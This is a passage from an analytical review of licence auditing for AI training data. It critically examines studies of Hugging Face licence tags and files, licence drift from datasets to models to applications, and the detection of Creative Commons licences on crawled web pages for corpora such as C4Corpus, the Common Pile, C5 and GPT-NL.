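| None of them | 1.4% | 2.2% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

The paper gives the recall of the search as 93.6%, which is the sum of the first two rows. This is the share of repositories in which the search found at least one licence, even if it missed others. The search found every licence in only 68.6% of repositories. For datasets, the two figures are 98.6% and 85.8%. Recall usually means the share of all licences that the search found, which cannot be calculated from these categories.

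The paper is also inconsistent about applications. The appendix states that the researchers ran no full scans on applications, yet its results include 380 of them. This discrepancy affects the combined figures but not the dataset figures.

Even the dataset figures are weak evidence of how often the filename search misses licence *texts*, because the test apparently compared lists of licences and not the files that contained them. Suppose a dataset has an MIT tag in its README and the full MIT text in a file called docs/terms_of_use.txt, which the pattern doesn't match. The filename search reports MIT because of the tag, and the full scan also reports MIT. The test therefore records a perfect match, even though the filename search missed the text. Nearly all the permissively labelled datasets have such a tag, so they were almost certain to pass whether or not the search found their licence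 texts.

The test can also overcount missed licences. A full scan also reads any data stored as plain text, so if a dataset consists of source code, ScanCode will find the licences of individual programs. The test will count these as missed, although they don't apply to the dataset as a whole. This may explain some of the 12.8% of datasets with partial matches.

Better measurement would probably not change the main result. Jewitt and colleagues argue that too many texts are missing for retrieval errors to explain, and this seems right. If the search had missed as many dataset licence texts as it found, the share of datasets with a text would still be only 7%. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025), which did not rely on this search, also found few licence files. It examined 187 of the most downloaded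 and most liked models on Hugging Face and found a LICENSE file in 26.

### Whether a tag is enough to grant permission

Jewitt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether an "MIT" label alone grants the licence. They treat licence files and notices, rather than metadata, as "the source of legal truth".

A rights holder who selects "mit" has arguably already given permission. Under US law, a non-exclusive licence doesn't have to be in writing, and the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted in *Jacob Maxwell v. Veeck* (1997) that an owner may grant one orally or by conduct. Publishing a dataset with an MIT tag shows permission more clearly than most conduct, and the tag refers to a standard text that anyone can look up. An older GitHub help page, *Open source licensing*, told programmers they could put licence information wherever they liked as long as their intention was clear.

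The hub's own rules partly support the reply. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), content that contains "notice of a reasonable and customary license" is meant to stay under that licence when others use it. A tag is plausibly such a notice, though the terms don't mention tags. The terms also provide that anyone who makes a repository public grants every user a licence to reproduce the content and make derivative works "through our Services and functionalities". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to online terms, lists the same clause in the May 2026 version. This clause covers datasets with no tag, so their users have at least some permission. However, the closing words may limit that permission to use on the site itself, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it for training elsewhere.

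People who redistribute software have long dealt with missing licence texts, which they treat as a defect to repair. *Guidelines clarification*, a message on the legal mailing list of the Linux distribution Fedora, points out that copyright holders don't have to include the licence text with their own work, but anyone who redistributes MIT, BSD or Apache software must include it. Fedora's *Licensing Guidelines* warn that a missing text can make it difficult or impossible for others to comply with the licence. Packagers are to ask the developers for the text, and if that fails, they may add the one they believe was intended. Fedora considers this a small risk for the packager.

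The two positions partly address different questions. The reply is stronger on whether permission exists, at least when the uploader owns the material, while Jewitt and colleagues are stronger on whether someone who redistributes the dataset can easily meet the licence conditions. Anyone can download the MIT text and add it, but only the owner can be sure whose name belongs in the copyright notice. If the owner never wrote a notice, there is arguably none to preserve, but a careful company would still want to ask the owner.

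"Compliant" is therefore a misleading word for an owner's repository, because owners don't breach their own licence by leaving out its text. The word fits better when someone has copied an MIT dataset from another site and dropped the licence text and copyright notice, which breaches the MIT conditions. The audit doesn't separate owners from re-uploaders, so the 96.5% of datasets without a licence text can't be read as a violation rate.

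The argument from the tag also depends on the tag identifying a single licence. According to the error message in the forum post, the accepted values include "cc", "bsd", "gpl" and "openrail", each of which could mean several licences. A dataset tagged "cc" may or may not allow commercial use, and if the licence text is missing, the user doesn't know the terms. Jewitt and colleagues limited their audit to three licences with precise tags, so they studied the cases where a missing text causes the least uncertainty.

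Adding the licence text wouldn't remove every doubt about what the licence covers. Stalnaker and colleagues found that MIT was the most common licence among tagged datasets, at 27.9%, but the MIT text grants rights in "software", and it is uncertain how that wording applies to a table of questions and answers.

A licence file also does not show that the person who added it had the right to grant the licence. The programmer who copied Jane Doe's GPL file put the full MIT text in the new repository. If the copyright line had the programmer's own name, that repository would pass the audit as compliant, while an owner's original dataset with only an MIT tag would fail.

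### Reading tags and files together

Tags are the better source for finding out which licence an uploader declared. Stalnaker and colleagues identified a licence for 165 of the 187 popular models. The tag was enough for 159 of these, while four models declared their licence only in a LICENSE file and two only in the text of the card. An auditor who searched for the usual filenames and skipped the README files would have recorded most of these models as unlicensed.

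Popular models are unusually well documented. In July 2024, 37.8% of all models and 27.6% of all datasets had a licence tag. In May 2026, RedMonk found no licence for almost 70% of about 2.9 million models. Searching for licence files recovers few of the missing licences. When Stalnaker and colleagues read the cards of the 100 most downloaded models without a tag, they found a licence elsewhere for 15. Nine of these had it only on a linked GitHub page, and two had a LICENSE file.

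Files are more useful for checking what a tag means. Of the 187 popular models, 22 had both a tag and a LICENSE file, and in six of them the two differed. Five of the mismatches were between closely related licences or different names for the same licence. In the sixth, the tag named a standard responsible-AI licence but the file contained entirely custom terms, so an auditor who recorded only the tag would have reported the wrong conditions for that model.

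Users can learn almost nothing from the tag "other" without further reading. Stalnaker and colleagues looked up the 25 most downloaded models with this tag, and ten had a LICENSE file that identified the actual licence. In a random sample of 25 more, four had a LICENSE file, but two of those files were empty, so checking that a file exists is not enough. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a later study, tracks only labels and so has to group "other" with missing licences.

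Of the 16 popular datasets with the licence tag "other", nine were compilations whose parts came under different terms. A single LICENSE file would not describe such a dataset properly either. In other cases, the text of a dataset card conflicts with its licence tags. Salesforce's wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has tags for CC BY-SA 3.0 and the GNU Free Documentation License, but the text of its card names only CC BY-SA 4.0.

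It can also be unclear whether a licence covers the data. The card of one popular dataset of chatbot conversations links to a GitHub repository whose licence explicitly covers only the code. The owner may have meant it to cover the dataset as well, but doesn't say so. An auditor who finds a LICENSE file beside a dataset should check whether it refers to the data or to code for loading it.

The table sets out what an auditor could record for some common combinations.

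| Tag | Licence file | Entry in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Declared MIT; text missing |
| MIT | MIT text | Declared MIT; text present |
| MIT | Different terms | Conflicting declarations; no conclusion yet |
| Other | Custom terms | Custom licence; a person must read it |
| Other | None, or empty | Licence claimed; terms unknown |
| None | MIT text | Declared MIT, if the file covers the data |
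| None | None | No declaration in tag or file; read the card and linked pages |

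## Following licence terms from dataset to model to application

Even a complete record of a dataset's licence tag and files omits the earlier works inside the dataset and the models and applications built with it. Auditors therefore follow the material through each step and compare the licences. A loss or change of terms along the way is called *licence drift*. Some researchers call every such change laundering, even if nobody has redistributed the original work.

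### Tracing by hand in 2023

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to follow instructions or do particular tasks. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to code and data. They then looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data, not just the accompanying code. They sorted the datasets by permitted use (commercial, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified), choosing the strictest category if a dataset had several licences.

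The three platforms gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. By searching further, the annotators reduced this to 31%. They also reported that 66% of the Hugging Face labels they analysed were in a different use category from the author's licence. Their published counts give 65%, and show that most of these differences are missing labels:

| Hugging Face compared with the annotators | Datasets | Share |
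|---|---|---|
| Same category | 655 | 35.3% |
| No licence on Hugging Face, but annotators found one | 894 | 48.1% |
| Licence on Hugging Face, but annotators found none | 175 | 9.4% |
| Both list a licence, and Hugging Face's is more permissive | 124 | 6.7% |
| Both list a licence, and Hugging Face's is stricter | 10 | 0.5% |

Mahari and colleagues describe 27% of the Hugging Face entries as too permissive. The counts match that figure only if a missing label is counted as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. In 6.7% of entries, the label clearly allows more than a licence the annotators found. The researchers think uploaders often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

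Some of the clear cases may also be debatable. The annotators treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its outputs to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms are a contract and may not bind someone who downloads a dataset that someone else generated. The percentages depend heavily on a few sources, since five of the 44 collections supplied 92% of the datasets.

### Linking datasets, models and applications

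Later audits extended the tracing to models and software. They link datasets, models and applications in a graph, where each path from a dataset through a model to an application is the kind of chain that Jewitt and colleagues used in their file audit. The links between a model and its sources come from the metadata on its Hugging Face page, which can list its training datasets and its *base model*, the earlier model that its developers adapted.

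This method can follow only the links publishers disclose. Of the 1.9 million models Jewitt and colleagues started with, 136,890 (7.1%) listed a training dataset, while 29.6% named a base model. Many of the rest are obscure, since fewer than 150,000 models had at least one "like". Among the liked models and their ancestors, 26% could be linked to a dataset, directly or through an earlier model. Disclosure is therefore better among models people have noticed, but most of these still can't be traced to a dataset.

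The disclosed links may also be incomplete. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model may list only the data added at that stage, and the researchers could match only 10,193 of 12,514 dataset names to a dataset on the site. Publishers who disclose their data might be more or less careful about licences than others, so the direction of the sample's bias is unknown.

### A model trained on 21 datasets

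The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meanings. It is labelled with the Apache-2.0 licence, and its page lists 21 training datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* found no declared licence for nine of these datasets and share-alike terms for three. It also found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use the model.

Comparing licences along the links produces two kinds of warning. The auditor has no record of permission for any use of the nine unlicensed datasets. The three share-alike datasets are licensed for use, but the model's licence omits their main condition.

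The Apache label records what the model's publisher permits, and the publisher may well have the right to license its own work on the model, so neither warning shows that the label is false. The dataset owners' terms may also apply, depending on whether training required their permission and whether the model counts as a derivative of the data. The law has not settled these questions. An auditor can record the model as declared Apache-2.0, list the 12 datasets, and note that the effect of their terms is unresolved.

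### Terms across 232,270 chains

*Don't Trust the Label* applies this comparison to 232,270 chains. The researchers grouped licences into categories such as permissive, copyleft, share-alike and machine-learning licences, and removed 32,161 chains containing a licence name they couldn't classify. The share-alike category includes both CC BY-SA and weak copyleft software licences such as the LGPL.

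In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence or was tagged "other". This includes chains in which only the final application lacks a licence, where the developer has not replaced anyone's terms with looser ones. In 91,067 chains (39.2%), an unlicensed item leads to a licensed one. This share is a better measure of how often a label may suggest permission that nobody recorded.

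The other 87,639 chains have a declared licence at all three steps. In 37.5% of these, at least one licence category disappears, most often between the dataset and the model. Permissive terms reach the application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations reaches it in less than 7%. Share-alike terms reach it in 4.7% (739 of 15,678 chains).

The contrast would appear even if developers ignored upstream licences altogether, so it does not establish that they respect permissive licences and strip away the others. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* reports that 90.6% of the licences detected in application repositories are permissive. If developers chose their usual licence for their own code, about nine tenths of permissive chains would end with a matching licence by chance, and few of the other chains would. The observed 95.1% is only slightly higher.

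Copyleft models are an exception. Applications that use them are copyleft 39.0% of the time, although only about 6% of repository licences are copyleft. This may be because some developers follow the model's terms, or because people who prefer copyleft tend to use one another's work.

#### How popular items dominate the count

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, so it can produce 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains. If all of them passed the study's filters, they would make up 15% of the total. The model's three share-alike datasets could account for up to 4,968 chains, nearly a third of the 15,678 used to calculate the share-alike survival rate. One publisher's choice of licence label can therefore greatly affect the result.

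The Wikipedia dataset also starts many chains (4,849), and only 86 of them (1.8%) preserve both its copyleft and its share-alike category. But Wikipedia offers most of its text under a choice of two licences, so a developer who follows one of them would count as having lost the other.

The number of chains also depends on how researchers construct them. Jewitt and colleagues counted only 124,278 in their earlier audit, although it included more datasets, models and applications. Chain counts help estimate how many applications a problem might reach, but an auditor measuring how common the problem is should also report the share of datasets and models affected.

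The most connected tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the links from unlicensed datasets to licensed models. ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has no declared licence on Hugging Face and is linked to 208 licensed models. If the owners of a few such datasets clarified their terms, auditors could resolve many licence chains at once.

Researchers can also weight models by use, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) does by counting downloads. It finds that licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing more open ones, and it attributes only 7% of downloads to models that developers derived from an original in two or more rounds.

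#### When a term is really lost

Researchers who call an obligation "lost" assume that the next item should have inherited it. This is doubtful for many applications. Their code usually refers to the model only by name, and the user's computer downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. The application's MIT licence then covers the application's code, and the model keeps its own licence.

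*Don't Trust the Label* reports that 314 of 321 licensed applications using the code model StarCoder don't have a machine-learning licence. StarCoder's restrictions still apply to the model in all 314, but someone who reads only the application's licence may not notice them. There is a much stronger case that an obligation has been lost if a developer copies the model's files into the application's repository, because the developer is then redistributing the model.

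### Changed terms and conflicting terms

Two licences can differ without conflicting, so *From Hugging Face to GitHub* applies its extended table of licence compatibility. It counts individual links instead of whole chains, and finds conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links from datasets to models and 35.5% of 362,424 links from models to applications.

In 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications, an application with a permissive licence uses a model with a machine-learning licence. Without these cases, the second figure would be 5.3%. The researchers also applied two older rule tables to the same stage. One from an earlier study of model reuse gave a conflict rate of 1.1%, and one from the European Commission gave 3.2%.

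The older tables are probably too lenient because they omit the restrictions in machine-learning licences, but the new table may be too strict. The researchers note that these licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms, even if its own code has a different licence. An MIT-licensed application that includes those terms could comply, so the MIT label alone does not establish a breach.

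Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, report a still higher rate, with conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains. Their rules flag a link if any term is looser downstream than upstream, as well as many links with missing licences. An MIT program that uses an Apache-2.0 model counts as a conflict, and so does an Apache-2.0 program that uses an MIT model. Pairs in which each side has an MIT licence, an Apache-2.0 licence or none make up more than four fifths of the conflicts between programs and models. Programmers routinely combine MIT and Apache-2.0 code by keeping both sets of notices, so many of these conflicts are unlikely to cause a dispute.

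The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11, rejected 9 and had not replied about the other 40. All 11 confirmed conflicts involved a Creative Commons or AI-specific licence. The sample is small and selective, but it suggests that auditors should first check combinations that include those licences.

There is a stronger case for applying a base model's licence terms to a derived model than for applying a training dataset's terms, because developers usually start from the base model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models. The licence changed in 15.0% of the pairs. When the parent was under Google's Gemma licence, which restricts use and must accompany derived models, the change was most often to Apache-2.0 or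 MIT.

The 15.0% also includes harmless changes, such as from MIT to Apache-2.0. Even so, a derived model that drops the Gemma terms is better evidence of a broken licence condition than a model whose licence label differs from its training data's. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the base model before the datasets.

### Whether copyright notices are preserved

A chain can keep the same licence category even if someone deletes a copyright notice that the licence requires. Jewitt and colleagues therefore searched for the notices. They started with the few datasets and models that had both a full licence text and a copyright notice. They reduced each notice to lower-case letters and digits, then looked for the resulting string in the items downstream.

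| Where the notice should appear | Cases | Notice found |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the dataset | 58 | 16 (27.6%) |
| Application using the model | 2,104 | 121 (5.8%) |
| Application with any such dataset or model upstream | 2,227 | 142 (6.4%) |
| Application with both upstream (both notices required) | 27 | 12 (44.4%) |

The first and last rows rest on very few cases. If the 58 links were independent, the true rate for models could be anywhere from about 18% to 40%, but links that share a dataset are not independent, so the range should be wider. The search can also miss a reworded notice, or find a false match if one organisation puts the same copyright line in its dataset and its model without copying either from the other.

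These rates don't measure compliance, because an application that downloads a model by name may not contain a copy that needs a notice, and the audit doesn't separate such applications from ones that include the model's files. The low rates do show that an auditor can rarely use copyright notices to trace an application back to its models and data.

### An AI agent that looks for sources

A graph that starts from a dataset's label can't detect licence laundering that happened before someone applied the label. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, the dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, but circulated under an MIT label. A program that read only the label would class Books3 as permissively licensed. If a developer then trained a model on Books3 and released it under Apache-2.0, the program would report that the permissive terms had been preserved. An auditor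 would have to check where the books came from to find the problem.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, automated this kind of search with AutoCompliance, an AI agent that browses the web. It starts at a dataset's page and looks for the full licence terms and the sources and tools the dataset's makers used. These may be other datasets, websites, AI models or software such as a translation service. The agent then repeats the search for each source or tool until it finds no more of them.

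The agent next scores every item on 18 criteria, which include permission to use and modify the data, limits on time and territory, and the presence of personal data. A dataset's overall rating uses the lowest score on each criterion from anywhere in its tree of sources. A dataset under CC BY can therefore get a poor rating if one of its sources forbids commercial use.

To test the search, Kim and colleagues drew 216 datasets from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five legal experts looked up the sources and licence terms, then discussed their findings and agreed on reference answers. Each answer is scored by its Jaccard index with the reference, so missed and extra items both lower the score.

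| Searcher | Sources | Licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.0% | 95.8% |
| Lawyers, each taking a share of the datasets | 64.2% | 87.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.0% | 39.8% |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.2% | 22.2% |

The agent took 53 seconds per dataset at a computing cost of $0.29, while the lawyers took 40 minutes at a cost of $207. The two general-purpose chatbots were versions from September 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

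The lawyers' low score for sources shows how easy it is to overlook one. Legal experts also wrote the reference answers, so those may have gaps too, and a genuine source that only the agent found would count as an error. The comparison covers finding sources and terms, but it doesn't test whether the agent's legal scores are right, although the ratings depend on them.

Kim and colleagues then ran the agent on 3,612 datasets, including 612 from the collections that Mahari and colleagues had traced. Together with their direct and indirect sources, these came to 17,429 items, and the longest path had 16 steps. Judged by their own terms alone, 2,852 datasets were suitable for commercial use. Only 605 of these (21%) were still suitable once the agent had taken their sources into account.

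The 2,852 items seem to come from the 5,534 with at least one known source, because the paper's counts for the three best ratings in that group add up to 2,852. If so, the 21% figure doesn't apply to datasets with no listed sources, whose ratings can't fall. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain, because no three of the paper's counts for the overall ratings add up to 605.

Much of the drop may reflect missing information. The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items (46%), mainly because, according to a manual review, the terms were not available online. Under the scoring rules, an item with unclear permission can't be rated suitable for commercial use, so a single source with no stated terms excludes every dataset built from it. This rule may be sensible for a cautious company, but the exclusion of the other 2,247 datasets doesn't show that anyone has forbidden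 their commercial use.

Taking the lowest score also magnifies errors. If a dataset has ten sources and the agent has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a restriction in each, the dataset has a 40% chance of being wrongly downgraded. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread through the tree and that the system treats all the licence information it collects as equally certain. According to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the company's public database of results, a proprietary formula combines the scores into the final rating. Outsiders therefore can't fully recalculate a rating, but they can open the source that lowered it and read the terms.

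## Detecting licences on crawled web pages

Web pages supply most of the text in large training datasets, and they have no licence files. Dataset builders usually start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007. Each new crawl contains 200 to 400 tebibytes of text, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of how it built the web corpus of that name. Researchers who want only openly licensed pages search each page's HTML code for signs of a Creative Commons licence. These signs are easy to find, but it is often unclear whether the licence covers the text or only a picture beside it.

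### Where a page states its licence

Creative Commons publishes every version of every licence at a fixed web address that contains the licence's type and version number. A link to that address therefore identifies the licence precisely. Publishers put the link, or some substitute for it, in several places:

| Marker | Usual position in the HTML | What a visitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata tag (`meta`) | The head, a block of information about the page | Nothing |
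| Structured data (JSON-LD) | A block of labelled facts for search engines | Nothing |
| `link` tag | The head | Nothing |
| Ordinary link (`a`) | Anywhere, often the footer or a photo caption | Words or a badge to click on |
| Badge without a link | Anywhere | A Creative Commons logo |
| Words without a link | Anywhere | A phrase such as "CC BY" |

Licence badges are so common that, according to Kandpal and colleagues, a search for the words "CC BY" misses a huge amount of text under that licence. A search for the licence's address does better, because most badges link to it. If a badge has no link, a program has to rely on the image's file name or description, because the archive probably doesn't contain the image itself. *C4Corpus* (Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych, 2016) reports that more than 99% of the records in one crawl were HTML pages.

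Public-domain texts are harder to find because they have no licence to link to. Creative Commons offers a Public Domain Mark for them, but Kandpal and colleagues found it on only a minority of these texts. GovInfo, the US government's document repository, explains the status of its texts in its site's small print, so a search of the individual documents would miss it.

### A licence for one photograph

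Suppose a blogger writes about a trip to Lisbon and illustrates the article with somebody else's photograph. In simplified form, the HTML might look like this:

```
<head>
  <title>Three days in Lisbon</title>
</head>
<body>
  <p>We took the tram up the hill ...</p>
  <img src="tram.jpg">
  <p>Photo: J. Silva,
     <a href="(address of the CC BY 4.0 licence)">CC BY 4.0</a></p>
  <p>The next morning ...</p>
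  <footer>© 2024 Ana Reis. All rights reserved.</footer>
</body>
```

Suppose a blogger illustrates an article with a CC BY photograph and credits it properly, with a link to the licence, as CC BY requires. The licence covers only the photograph, but a program that searches for the link will label the whole page CC BY. If the page then goes into a text corpus, the corpus will contain the article, which nobody has licensed, and leave out the photograph.

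Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that no automated method can determine which item on a page a licence covers. Part of the difficulty is that a "work" in copyright law needn't correspond to a document, a file or an HTML tag.

Pages with several licences are a further problem. A blog's home page may show extracts from many articles, each under different terms, and a gallery may have a different licence for every picture. A page may also link to a Creative Commons licence only because its author is discussing copyright. A licence that covers the whole text may not cover quotations in it. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of US government publications, which are in the public domain but may quote books still in copyright.

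### Why an audit needs the original HTML

Corpus builders remove menus, advertisements, headers and footers because a model learns little from them. Habernal and colleagues used an algorithm called jusText, which divides a page into blocks of text and classifies each block by features such as its length and proportion of links. A licence notice in a footer is short and may consist almost entirely of a link, so jusText is likely to remove it. Even if the notice is kept, converting the page to plain text removes the link's address, so a notice that reads "Some rights reserved" no longer identifies a licence.

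On the Lisbon page, this step would probably remove "All rights reserved" from the footer and might leave "CC BY 4.0" in the caption. Someone reading only the extracted text would then have more reason to infer the wrong licence than someone who saw the original page.

Habernal and colleagues call this step "always destructive" and tell users to check every licence against the original HTML, so they recorded where each original file was stored. Common Crawl stores pages in WARC, an archive format that preserves each page as the server sent it. An auditor can use the record's identifier and the file's path to retrieve the version that the crawler downloaded, even if the publisher has since changed the page or its licence. If a corpus contains only text, the auditor has to find the page first.

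### C4Corpus: matching a pattern

Habernal and colleagues wrote a regular expression for links to Creative Commons licences and ran it on the HTML before they extracted the text. Their program sorted pages into seven licence types and had a separate label, "CC-Undetermined", for cases such as a blog's home page whose articles have different licences.

The Common Crawl archive of November 2015 had about 2.05 billion records. Licence detection and the removal of duplicates left more than 12 million pages in 53 languages, with 10.8 billion tokens. The resulting corpus is described as freely licensed, but 37% of its 7.7 million English pages have licences that prohibit commercial use or altered versions. Those pages would not meet the definition of "open" used for the Common Pile.

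On 100 English pages that the researchers labelled by hand, the program had a precision of 97.97% and a recall of 100%. These figures are a poor guide to the wider web, because the pages came from a separate crawl of sites chosen for their links to Creative Commons. The precision figure is consistent with 97 correct results out of 99, which would mean that only three of the 100 pages had no licence and that the program wrongly reported a licence on two of those three. Precision would probably be much lower on a general crawl, where most pages are unlicensed. In the researchers' sample of Common Crawl, the program found a licence on only 1.1% of English pages.

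The test also checked only whether a page had any Creative Commons licence, so mistaking CC BY-NC for CC BY would not have counted as an error, though the difference matters a great deal to a company. The perfect recall is no more informative, because the sites were chosen in a way that favoured pages that link to a licence over pages that show an unlinked badge or name the licence in plain text.

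An earlier, larger test gave a much worse result. Barbaresi and Würzner, cited by Habernal and colleagues, looked for links to Creative Commons on 160,000 German blogs in 2014 and reported an accuracy of 0.65 on 2,500 automatically classified blogs. Blogs may be especially hard because bloggers often borrow pictures, but they are also a large part of what the pattern finds. The blog host blogspot.com was the second-largest source of English pages in C4Corpus.

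### The Common Pile: checking the largest sites by hand

Kandpal and colleagues adapted the C4Corpus pattern and ran it over 52 crawls, the latest from 2024. The resulting dataset, the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma Creative Commons Common Crawl*, contains 259.7 million English documents.

The researchers expected many false positives, so they ranked the web domains by how much text each supplied and checked the top 1,000 by hand. They kept the 537 domains whose Creative Commons licence applied to all of the text, rather than only to part of it or to embedded media.

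The 46% failure rate is the best evidence in these projects of how often a marker is misleading on ordinary web pages. It is much higher than the 2% error in the C4Corpus test, but it is a share of domains, not pages. A news site with one openly licensed column would fail, even if the pattern had labelled that column correctly. The largest domains may also differ from the rest. Kandpal and colleagues don't say how many pages the rejected domains held or why each domain failed, so the share of wrongly labelled pages could be well above or below 46%.

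The number of documents fell much further than the number of domains. Kandpal and colleagues list 51.1 million documents in the raw version of this collection and 6.9 million in the version they prepared for training. Wrong licences don't explain most of this drop. The figure of 259.7 million is a total over crawls that the researchers filtered separately, so it can include the same page many times. They also dropped every domain outside the top 1,000, whatever its licence. The final reduction came from preparing the text for training, with filters for language, quality, length and toxicity.

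#### Why the researchers distrusted automatic detection

Kandpal and colleagues say they have not found a reliable way to identify licensed text automatically and that they often resorted to manual review. They blame the many ways of stating the same licence and publishers who don't understand the terms they use. Some publishers write "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", while others put "All rights reserved" next to "CC-BY". A copyright line beside a Creative Commons licence is normal because the owner keeps the copyright, but a claim to reserve all rights contradicts the licence. A program can't determine which one the publisher meant. A site's terms of use may also conflict with its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers.

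The researchers made an exception for code repositories, where they relied on the labels in The Stack, whose weaknesses are described above.

#### Checks on other sources

Many of the Common Pile's sources come with their own licence records, and Kandpal and colleagues double-checked some of these. For the Directory of Open Access Books, they compiled a list of acceptable licence statements and kept a book only if one appeared in its opening or closing pages. In LibreTexts, a library of online textbooks, they looked for a licence statement in every section. They also downloaded about 330,000 archived wikis with open licences and removed material from those that seemed to contain a lot of text posted under an open licence by people without the rights to it, such as collections of song lyrics.

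They considered licence laundering "rampant" on YouTube, so instead of relying on the CC BY label that uploaders can choose, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently published original material. This gave them 1.1 million videos.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) accepted more of these labels. They included transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos with a CC BY label. They also took scientific papers from OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence information is known to be inaccurate. Both teams describe their data as openly licensed, so the term does not show how thoroughly the licences were checked. Langlais and colleagues were more cautious about crawled web pages, which they left out entirely because earlier projects had "struggled with license identification".

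### C5: recording where the marker is

A pattern search can find a licence's address anywhere in a page's code, but it doesn't easily show which part of the page the address belongs to. The Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus (C5) was designed to keep that information. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* how they used C5 to collect web text for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model funded by the Dutch government.

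C5's software turns each page into a tree of nested elements, as a browser does, and searches the tree. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *commoncrawl-creativecommons*, explains the procedure:

1. Collect every Creative Commons marker on the page.
2. For each marker, record the licence type and version, the kind of marker, and whether it is in the head or the footer. An element counts as a footer if it has the HTML tag for one or the word "footer" in its ID or class name.
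3. Rank the markers by kind: metadata tags come first, then structured data, `link` tags and ordinary links. Within each kind, prefer markers in the head, then those in the footer.
4. Use the top marker as the best guess, and set a flag if the page has markers for different licence types.

The ranking is based on the reasonable assumption that a publisher who puts a licence in a page's metadata probably means it to cover the whole page, whereas a licence link in the middle of an article may be a photo credit.

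On the Lisbon page, C5 would find one ordinary link, outside both the head and the footer, and its best guess would still be CC BY. It would not report a conflict, because it compares only Creative Commons licences with one another and "All rights reserved" isn't one. A user who relied on the label would make the same mistake as with C4Corpus. Discarding links in the body of the page would avoid this mistake, but would also lose pages whose authors put a genuine licence notice at the end of the article.

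C5's creators have processed seven crawls, which yielded 147.7 million documents and 149 billion tokens. The totals of the three projects are not directly comparable:

| | C4Corpus | Common Pile, before the domain check | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawls | 1 | 52 | 7 |
| Languages | 53 | English | 8 |
| Licences | All Creative Commons types | CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 | All Creative Commons types |
| Duplicates | Removed | Removed within each crawl | Kept |
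| Documents | Over 12 million | 259.7 million | 147.7 million |

C5 has about 13 million English documents per crawl, compared with 5 million for the Common Pile. But C5 also includes the NC and ND licences, duplicates and low-quality pages, so the difference doesn't show that parsing finds more licences than pattern matching. Comparing the two methods would require running both on the same pages and checking the results by hand. According to the README, false positives remain even after users filter by the marker's position, and parsing is much slower than a pattern search.

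### What survived GPT-NL's filters

Van Oort and colleagues wanted no false positives, so they filtered C5 in three steps. First, they grouped the documents by domain and removed domains without CC BY, CC0 or the Public Domain Mark. They excluded share-alike licences in case a trained model counts as a derivative work. Next, they kept only documents with a licence marker in the header or footer. Licences in these positions often apply to an entire site, which makes checking by hand practical. Finally, they checked domains with more than 250,000 words by hand and kept only those whose licences they could confirm.

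The manual step was necessary because a marker in the footer can refer to only a small part of the page. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer stating that the site's icons are under CC BY. C5 would record a CC BY licence in the footer, just as it would if the site's entire text were under CC BY.

Only 37 million words remained, so there were at most 148 remaining domains if each had more than 250,000 words. The final corpus lists this collection as 0.04 billion Dutch tokens and no English ones, so the fairest comparison is with the 2.76 billion Dutch tokens in C5, of which about 1.5% remained.

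The other 98.5% can't be read as an error rate, because the filters also removed duplicates, share-alike pages such as those of Wikipedia, correctly licensed pages with the marker in another position, and every small site. Van Oort and colleagues don't report how many domains they checked or how many failed, which would have given some measure of C5's precision. The result does show how little text was left when a team insisted on near certainty and had time to check only the larger sites.

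The GPT-NL corpus contains 6.2 billion Dutch tokens of machine-translated YouTube transcripts from Common Corpus, roughly 150 times as much as its filtered web text. Kandpal and colleagues left out this transcript collection because they doubted its licence labels. The GPT-NL team therefore applied a much stricter licence test to web pages than to transcripts, although both count as permissively licensed.

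### Language models as judges of scope

Langlais and colleagues hope that researchers can overcome the problem of scope by selecting good domains and having a language model annotate the content. According to the Common Pile's *Creative Commons Common Crawl*, the project's builders tried a version of this by asking OpenAI's o3 model to examine each domain and identify the openly licensed ones. A second team rechecked the domains that the model rejected but the first human checker had approved.

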